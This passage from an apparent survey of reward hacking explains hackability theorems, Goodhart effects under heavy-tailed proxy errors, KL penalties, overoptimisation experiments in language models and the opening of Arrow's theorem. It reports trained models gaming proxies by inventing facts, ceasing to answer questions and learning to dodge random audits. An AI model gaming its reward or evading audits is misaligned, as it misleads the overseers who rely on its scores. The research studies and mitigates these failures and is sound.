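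Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the unrewarded kitchen is never worth more than an extra rewarded room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can also be hackable if their true values differ. It is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

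### Why almost no proxy qualifies

The robot in these examples follows fixed plans. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, and one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1 respectively.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. A constant proxy is useless for training, and a proxy with the same ranking is equivalent to the true objective, like the rescaled and shaped reward functions in the previous section.

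Even when a proxy ranks individual answers correctly, optimising it can lower the true reward, because a policy can mix answers. Suppose an assistant can give a poor, an adequate or an excellent answer to one question. The answers' true values are 0, 4 and 10, and their proxy scores are 0, 9 and 10, so both reward functions put them in the same order. The possible policies form a triangle with an answer at each corner, and the closer a policy is to a corner, the more often it gives that answer. A policy that tosses a coin between the poor and the excellent answer lies halfway along one side and scores 5 on both functions. Always giving the adequate answer scores 9 on the proxy but only 4 on the true reward, so switching to it from the coin toss raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

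The policies with a true value of 4 form a line through the adequate corner, which is straight because expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities. This line meets the opposite side 40 per cent of the way from poor to excellent, while the line of policies with a proxy score of 9 meets it at 90 per cent. Every policy strictly between the two lines is better than the adequate answer but scores lower on the proxy. This wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide.

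Longer tasks work the same way. If F(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, the policy's expected reward is

J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

Each policy is a point with these visit counts as its coordinates, and each reward function increases fastest in one direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and the policies at its two ends form a hackable pair. The argument needs only enough room to take a small step in any direction. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help because both sets still have that room.

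Summaries of the theorem often overstate it. The abstract of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions only the constant case, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) likewise treats a constant reward function as the only way to get an unhackable pair. This leaves out pairs that rank policies identically, as well as the condition on the set of policies.

### Finite sets of policies

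If only finitely many policies are available, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. For example, if the assistant must always give the same answer, a proxy that scores the three answers 0, 10 and 10 never reverses the true order, although it can't distinguish adequate from excellent. The proof gradually changes the true reward function into one that reverses the order of two policies. The two must tie before their order reverses, and the proxy is the function at that point.

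*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. Suppose the only policies are to always give the poor answer, to always give the excellent one, or to toss a coin between them. Under any reward function, the coin toss scores halfway between the other two, so if any two policies tie, all three do.

The finite case covers a company choosing between ten finished versions of its assistant, but not training, which adjusts the probabilities of answers continuously. The theorem also proves only that an unhackable proxy exists, and building one by this method requires knowing the true reward function.

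### Leaving something out

The proxy and the true objective in a hackable pair may differ only trivially. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising a proxy can cause arbitrarily large harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of goods, and a person's utility increases with each of them. The goods share a limited budget, and each has a minimum level. A robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the goods and keeps raising it towards its maximum.

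If this process converges, every good the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could raise the proxy further by slightly reducing an omitted good and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

Optimising a proxy is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy that omits a good eventually pushes a person's utility below any given level, provided that the good's minimum is low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Diminishing returns are a typical cause of compactness, because each further unit of a good then adds less utility for the resources it uses.

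Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a good uses twice as much of the budget as the last. The proxy counts only happiness. The world starts with 3 of each good, and the robot uses up the spare budget to increase happiness before it starts reducing beauty.

| State | Happiness (proxy) | Beauty (omitted) | True utility |
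|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Beauty cut to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The best possible state has about 3.32 of each good and a utility of 6.64. In Neth's version beauty cannot fall below 0, so utility stops falling at 4.25. If beauty can go below 0, meaning the world can become ugly, happiness still never exceeds 4.32, and utility falls by almost one for each further unit of beauty the robot removes. With no floor on beauty, the loss is unlimited.

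Whether optimising a proxy does harm depends partly on the shape of the budget. If a unit of either good always uses the same amount of the budget, and a unit of the measured good is worth twice as much as a unit of the omitted one, every transfer from the omitted good to the measured one is an improvement, so optimising the proxy does no harm.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it can hold when optimisation makes things better, as in the example, where a world that starts with 2 of each good and a floor of 0 improves from 4 to 4.25. It is also too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes requiring that some omitted good starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than the starting state. This condition holds when the world starts with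 3 of each good but not when it starts with 2. Whenever it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but neither condition determines how soon.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system in which true utility depends on four goods whose squares can add up to at most 100. True utility can't fall below −20, so the harm in this example is limited. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

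### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the robot to change any good that the proxy omits. In the example, beauty stays at 3, happiness rises to 3.58 and utility reaches 6.58, close to the best possible. With the omitted goods fixed, the proxy can be set up so that any gain in it is an equal gain in true utility. The difficulty is getting a robot to leave alone the many things that nobody has written down.

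The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up one good only to get more of another. The person should choose a proxy that covers the goods with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility for a little extra budget. With 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a little extra budget produces four times as much beauty as happiness, so the proxy should switch to beauty. Utility then rises from 6 towards 6.64, and the person must stop the robot when the two goods are equal. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react.

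Combining the remedies works even better when there are many goods. The process converges to the best possible state if the proxy covers only the most sensitive and the least sensitive good, the robot leaves the others alone, and the person keeps updating which two goods those are.

Neth objects that choosing the right goods requires measuring every good and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding approach is to optimise until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. That still relies on someone noticing the harm in time, and it may be delayed or have other causes.

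### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. Each policy's visit counts define a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy increases fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one in which the true reward increases fastest, the proxy and the true reward both rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

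The assistant from the first section is an example. Its vague, careful and wrong answers had proxy scores of 3, 7 and 9 and true values of 2, 9 and 1. Suppose it starts by giving each answer a third of the time, for an average true value of 4. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to give the vague answer less often and replace it mostly with the wrong one. Once the vague answer is gone, the assistant gives the careful answer 40 per cent of the time and the wrong one 60 per cent, and the average true value has risen to 4.2. After that, the proxy can rise only if the wrong answer replaces the careful one, which lowers the average true value to 1.

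Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, to test how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They made each proxy by blending the true reward function with another random one. In 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation got stronger. The figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of the rate for proxies that developers use.

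They also derived a rule for when to stop. The developer supplies an angle θ, the furthest that the true reward's direction could be from the proxy's. If a training step makes an angle α with the proxy's direction, it could make an angle of up to α + θ with the true one, and above 90 degrees the true reward might fall. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which α exceeds 90° − θ. In terms of quantities that a developer can calculate, it should stop when

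(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit distance).

This stopping rule guarantees that no training step lowers the true reward, as long as the true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's. If the gain per unit distance shrinks steadily during training, no other stopping point on the path gives a better worst-case true reward.

In the assistant example, the two directions are about 86 degrees apart. With θ set to this angle, training stops when the vague answer disappears, at a true value of 4.2. This avoids the fall to 1 but leaves the assistant far below the 9 it would reach by always giving the careful answer. A developer who wrongly assumed the angle was below about 19 degrees would let training continue to the wrong answer.

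Early stopping prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as one possible true reward might fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The exact calculation also becomes infeasible in large environments, so they used an approximation.

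### Guarantees that remain possible

The theorem about stochastic policies rules out a guarantee that covers every pair of policies, but it doesn't predict that a particular proxy will fail at a particular strength of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability leaves open whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. Some hackable pairs hardly matter. One might consist of ordinary dishwashing and a policy that solves climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover the second policy.

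A weaker requirement is to rule out only large reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions. It first extends the theorem about hackable pairs to planning with an inaccurate model, and finds that a finite set of policies is not enough to guarantee safety there. It then allows reversals of up to ε, counting a pair only if the model and reality rank it in opposite orders and both by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, measured by total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No such pair exists as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

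H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and a model error of 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, extends the horizon about tenfold, to 101 steps.

A similar bound for reward functions follows from the definitions. If the proxy is within 0.01 of the true reward for every state and action, and the effective horizon is ten steps, no policy's total reward differs by more than 0.1 between the two. The functions therefore cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than 0.1. Keeping the proxy that accurate is hard in situations its designers never tested.

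Developers can also require only that the optimised policy do no worse than a trusted one. Under a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy has a lower true reward than a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy for the worst case over all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. The developer has to know or estimate the required correlation, as with the angle in the stopping rule.

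Another option is to limit how strongly the proxy is optimised. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. It also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that use a proxy to choose among a model's candidate answers. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then starts to fall, it never recovers, so someone who can measure it can stop when it starts to fall. Whether the true reward peaks at all can depend on how the proxy's errors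 are distributed, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies.

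## Errors in the proxy under strong optimisation

Researchers study how a proxy's errors affect optimisation by writing the proxy score U as the true value V plus an error X, then asking what true value to expect from an answer with a very high score. Such a score can come from high true value or a large error, so the expected value depends on which of the two is more likely to be extreme.

### A score of 20

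Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. By a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove, the expected true value at a score of u is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

which here is u/2. A score of 20 implies an expected true value of 10. Half of the optimisation goes into error, but the true value keeps rising.

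If the error follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the distribution looks much like a normal one in the middle, but the probability that the error exceeds a large value x falls only about as fast as 1/x³.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
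| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With Student-t error, the expected true value peaks at a score of about 3, then falls back towards its overall average of 0. A true value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a true value of 0, whereas an error of 20 is only about 18,000 times less likely than no error. A score of 20 therefore almost certainly comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer.

The Student-t distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns for independent V and X. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold approaches the overall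 average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

The simulations also covered best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With normal error, the gains in true value never reversed for N up to 65,536. With Student-t or lognormal error, the true value started to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases, and at a much larger N in the sixth. With Lévy error, which has an even heavier tail, the true value never rose clearly above zero.

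### Weak, strong and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy and the goal remain correlated among the highest-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation disappears, making further optimisation useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative, making further optimisation harmful.

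If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes exactly zero beyond some threshold and the expected goal stays level. If goal and error are both normal, the correlation also tends to zero, but extremely slowly. With a power-law error, whose density falls like a fixed power of x, the correlation turns negative. Suppose that density falls like 1/x⁴ and someone keeps only candidates that score above 10. Those with the worst goal value, 0, then score 15 on average, and those with the best, 1, score 14.5. The worst candidates need the largest errors to pass the threshold, and power-law errors tend to exceed a threshold by an amount proportional to it. When both goal and error follow power laws, the one with the thicker tail dominates high proxy scores, so a goal with a thicker tail than the error makes the proxy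 more reliable as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn the power-law result into a rough limit on selection. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selection should keep at least about the top half of candidates. A correlation of 0.99 allows keeping only the top 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. The limit doesn't apply to every tail distribution. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, harm begins only when selecting about the top one in four million.

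All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without independence, in which the error's tail is thicker where the goal's value is lower. Although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, selecting for the proxy drives the expected goal to minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender system shows how such errors might arise. It recommends one item after another to a user, whose stated taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the recommender, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best true result was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true result of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but they suspect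 that feedback between an algorithm and its users often produces heavy tails.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. The correlation between proxy and goal still tends to zero, but the expected goal goes to infinity, which they call a benign Goodhart's law. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

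m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

If the goal has variance 1 and the error 0.25, each extra point on the threshold adds 0.8 points of true value when the goal and the error are independent, 0.73 when their covariance is 0.2 and 0.94 when it is −0.2. The condition on the variances matters because, with an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point reduces true value by 0.25 points, even though neither the goal nor the error is heavy-tailed.

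In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when the goal is near zero, its minimum. Selecting for the proxy then selects for a goal of zero. In this example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case suggests. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which answers have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

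### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers who use preference training rarely optimise the proxy alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, hoping to stay among answers on which the reward model is accurate. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) the trained model's, it is

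D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

in units called nats. A model that moves from choosing evenly between two answers to choosing one of them 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats. Training then maximises the average proxy score minus β × D(P‖Q), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail. If the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive divergence, some policy has an average proxy score above the target while staying within that divergence of the starting model. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t for a fixed c. It keeps relative probabilities unchanged among the answers below t and among those above it. Since the latter score more than t, the average rises by at least about c. The divergence is at most about (c/t) ×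 ln(1/q), where q is the starting probability of scoring above t. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

If the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t³, it scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that does so once in a hundred raises the average score by at least about c = 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. With a threshold of a million, the high-scoring answers need to appear only once in 100,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

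The result also applies to language models, even though they write an answer token by token, because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value is light-tailed, it can't improve much when the policy diverges only slightly from the starting model. The policy ends up with an arbitrarily high proxy score and about the same true value as the starting model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

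The theorem assumes that nobody corrects the proxy, and it proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the proxy score and the divergence are more likely to both grow, so true value could grow too. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. A model that already gives occasional answers with huge errors can then raise its average score by making those errors larger, without increasing the divergence, while the quality of its other answers declines.

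The same paper proves the opposite for light-tailed, independent errors. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(U/β), up to a common factor. Because e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β) and V and X are independent, the distribution of V changes as if the developer had optimised V directly. With standard normal V and X and β = 0.1, the average proxy score is 20 and the average true value is 10. The error doesn't lower the true value, but it raises the policy's KL divergence from the starting distribution from 50 nats to 100.

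This result also breaks down without independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a standard normal true value V whose error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers with V between −1 and 1. They give the limit of the expected true value as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because among these answers, those with V closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Either way, the expected true value stays bounded, however high the score.

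### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the condition of their theorem holds for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one derived from Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts by Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. The Starling scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Since a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens, Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling is probably light-tailed too.

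Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also used a search method, developed for attacks on chat models, to look for the highest-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama's probability of generating it was about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

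This evidence suggests that the theorem's condition did not hold for the models tested, but it is limited. The tests measured scores, not errors, although light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. Both models are small by current standards, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. A finite set of possible answers can't strictly have a heavy tail, so the practical question is whether scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to values large enough to matter.

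*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. In 5,000 scores sampled for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, the upper tails closely followed a normal curve, although a sample of that size shows little about events much rarer than one in 5,000. Findings of heavier tails also need care, because *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of tail shape can produce false positives.

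Kwa and colleagues could still produce the failure deliberately. They treated a reward model's score as the true value, added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained Pythia 1B on the sum, adjusting the KL penalty to aim for 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but had more uses of "the" than usual. By the end, "the" filled the text and the proxy score had passed a billion. Limiting each reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

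### Overoptimisation in language models

Light tails haven't prevented overoptimisation of reward models. In the classic measurements, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model because human labels are expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

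The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy and the method, the curves followed

gold score = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and gold score = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Under the first formula, best-of-n loses all its gains in gold score at four times the divergence at which that score peaks. Under the second, reinforcement learning loses its gains at about 7.4 times its own peak divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same divergence.

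The falling curves don't match what the theorem predicts for light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so that whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse. They don't rule out that the proxies in those experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how normal distributions alone can produce a fall. They consider questions with correct and incorrect answers, and suppose that a reward model's scores are normal within each group. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect ones vary more. With few candidates the higher average decides the outcome, and with many the larger spread does, until the chosen answer is almost always wrong. The best incorrect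 answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp((gap in averages)² / (2 × (gap in standard deviations)²)).

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it happens at about 270,000. So a small difference in spread can determine whether a company ever runs into the problem.

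Best-of-n needs no training, so a company can choose n after the model is finished. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, gives a method that converts each proxy score into its rank among the model's answers, from 0 to 1, and finds the n at which the average true reward stops rising. Suppose the true reward equals the rank, except that the top 5 per cent of answers are worthless. A single answer then averages a true reward of 0.45. Best-of-4 averages 0.62, the highest for any n, and best-of-50 averages 0.07.

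The experiments used answers by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, 12,600 for each of 800 prompts, and took an existing reward model, AlpacaRM, as the true reward. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Whenever the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, the method found the peak. A softer rule, which usually but not always picks the top-scoring answer, reached the same peak without the later fall. In a separate simulation, the proxy and true reward differed only on the top 5 per cent of answers. There, with about 50 or more candidates, the softer rule gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. The method requires some true scores for calibration, perhaps from a slower and more accurate judge.

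Preference training methods that don't use a reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect.

In more recent experiments, the true reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies from the same two families and measured true quality with two larger reward models. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in true quality. True quality stopped improving, but it fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker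 penalty, true quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

The average stayed flat, but the models' behaviour changed greatly. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions, and the Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 35 to 2 per cent. The average did not reveal either failure because the prompts used to calculate it rarely contained questions of this kind.

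In some runs, accuracy falls very early in training while the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Over the whole run, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

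The harmful policy is close to its starting point, as in catastrophic Goodhart, but its proxy reward stayed small, and the theorem is about arbitrarily high scores. The logged divergence may also understate how far the policy moved, because training software often reports an average per token. An average of 0.007 nats per token comes to 3.5 nats over a 500-token answer.

### Choosing a penalty and correcting the proxy

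The KL theorem concerns one kind of penalty. Another, the Rényi divergence of order 2, ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x), penalises enormous increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the policy that scores above 1,000 once in a hundred answers has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a Rényi divergence of 11.5. With a threshold of a million, the KL divergence nearly vanishes, while the Rényi divergence grows to 18.4. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence prevents unbounded proxy scores for sub-Weibull distributions, which include some heavy tails but not power laws. The result does not guarantee that the true value improves.

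Experiments differ on how useful the KL penalty is. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with the penalty than without it. The two findings are compatible, since a penalty that acts like early stopping helps whenever training would otherwise run past the peak. The 2025 paper also found the penalty unnecessary after the reward model was fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers.

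The path training takes also matters. A developer can train for a while, make the result the new starting model and train again with the same penalty. In theory, the optimal policy after k rounds is the same as after a single round with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that repeated rounds gave roughly the same proxy reward as the single round but a significantly higher true reward. A theorem about the optimal policy cannot explain this difference.

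The theorems also assume that the proxy stays fixed. In practice, developers can collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that the policy loses reward in the next round if it keeps exploiting the same errors. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each further round helps less. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead proposes a reward model that adapts to the policy's internal states during training. In one of its examples, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies.

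Wang and colleagues randomly audited a small share of training answers, replacing the proxy reward with the true one and deducting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Raising the share from 2 to 20 per cent, while lowering the penalty to keep its expected value the same, improved the model's win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large penalties were hardly better than none. When audits targeted suspicious answers, a few more answers than expected scored just below the threshold that triggered a check, a first sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits. Audits add information about the true objective, much as the second channel does in Shannon's theorem, but they need an evaluator more reliable than the proxy.

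### Recognising the catastrophic regime

A fall in true quality doesn't show that a deployed system is in the heavy-tailed regime that Kwa and colleagues describe, because light-tailed errors can cause one too. The developer would have to measure the proxy's errors by having reliable judges evaluate the highest-scoring answers and comparing their verdicts with the proxy's scores. In the heavy-tailed regime, the gap between the two should keep growing as selection gets stricter, in the pattern expected of a heavy tail. Testing each type of question separately would guard against mistaking a mixture of light-tailed distributions for a heavy-tailed one.

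Training would also leave traces. The average proxy score would be very high while the divergence over whole answers stayed small, and the true value would be about the same as the starting model's. A tiny share of answers would account for almost all the gain in proxy score. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, removing the top-scoring 1 per cent of answers would eliminate the gain. In ordinary overoptimisation, as in Wang and colleagues' models, the gain comes from features that appear in a large share of answers, such as extra formatting or invented details.

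If a reward model's scores always lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a policy's average score to the square root of half its KL divergence from the starting model. A policy within 0.02 nats of that model can therefore gain at most 0.1. Bounded scores can still rank answers wrongly, and Kwa and colleagues note that they can introduce a new error when the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program whose rewards stop at a fixed limit may receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

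## Arrow's theorem and the combination of many people's rankings

The theorems about proxies assume one true objective. But an assistant that serves the public affects many people, who may rank its possible answers differently. Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Kenneth Arrow founded the modern field in the early 1950s by proving that no such rule can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable.

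### Arrow's conditions

Suppose two or more people rank at least three answers, and a rule combines their rankings into one group ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists what Arrow required of the rule. It must work for any rankings people might submit. The group ranking must compare every pair of answers, and if it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must place A above B.

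Arrow also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's order of A and B may depend only on how each person orders A and B, not on anyone's opinion of C. Finally, he ruled out a dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one answer over another always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

Majority voting seems to meet these conditions until people disagree in a particular way.

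| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

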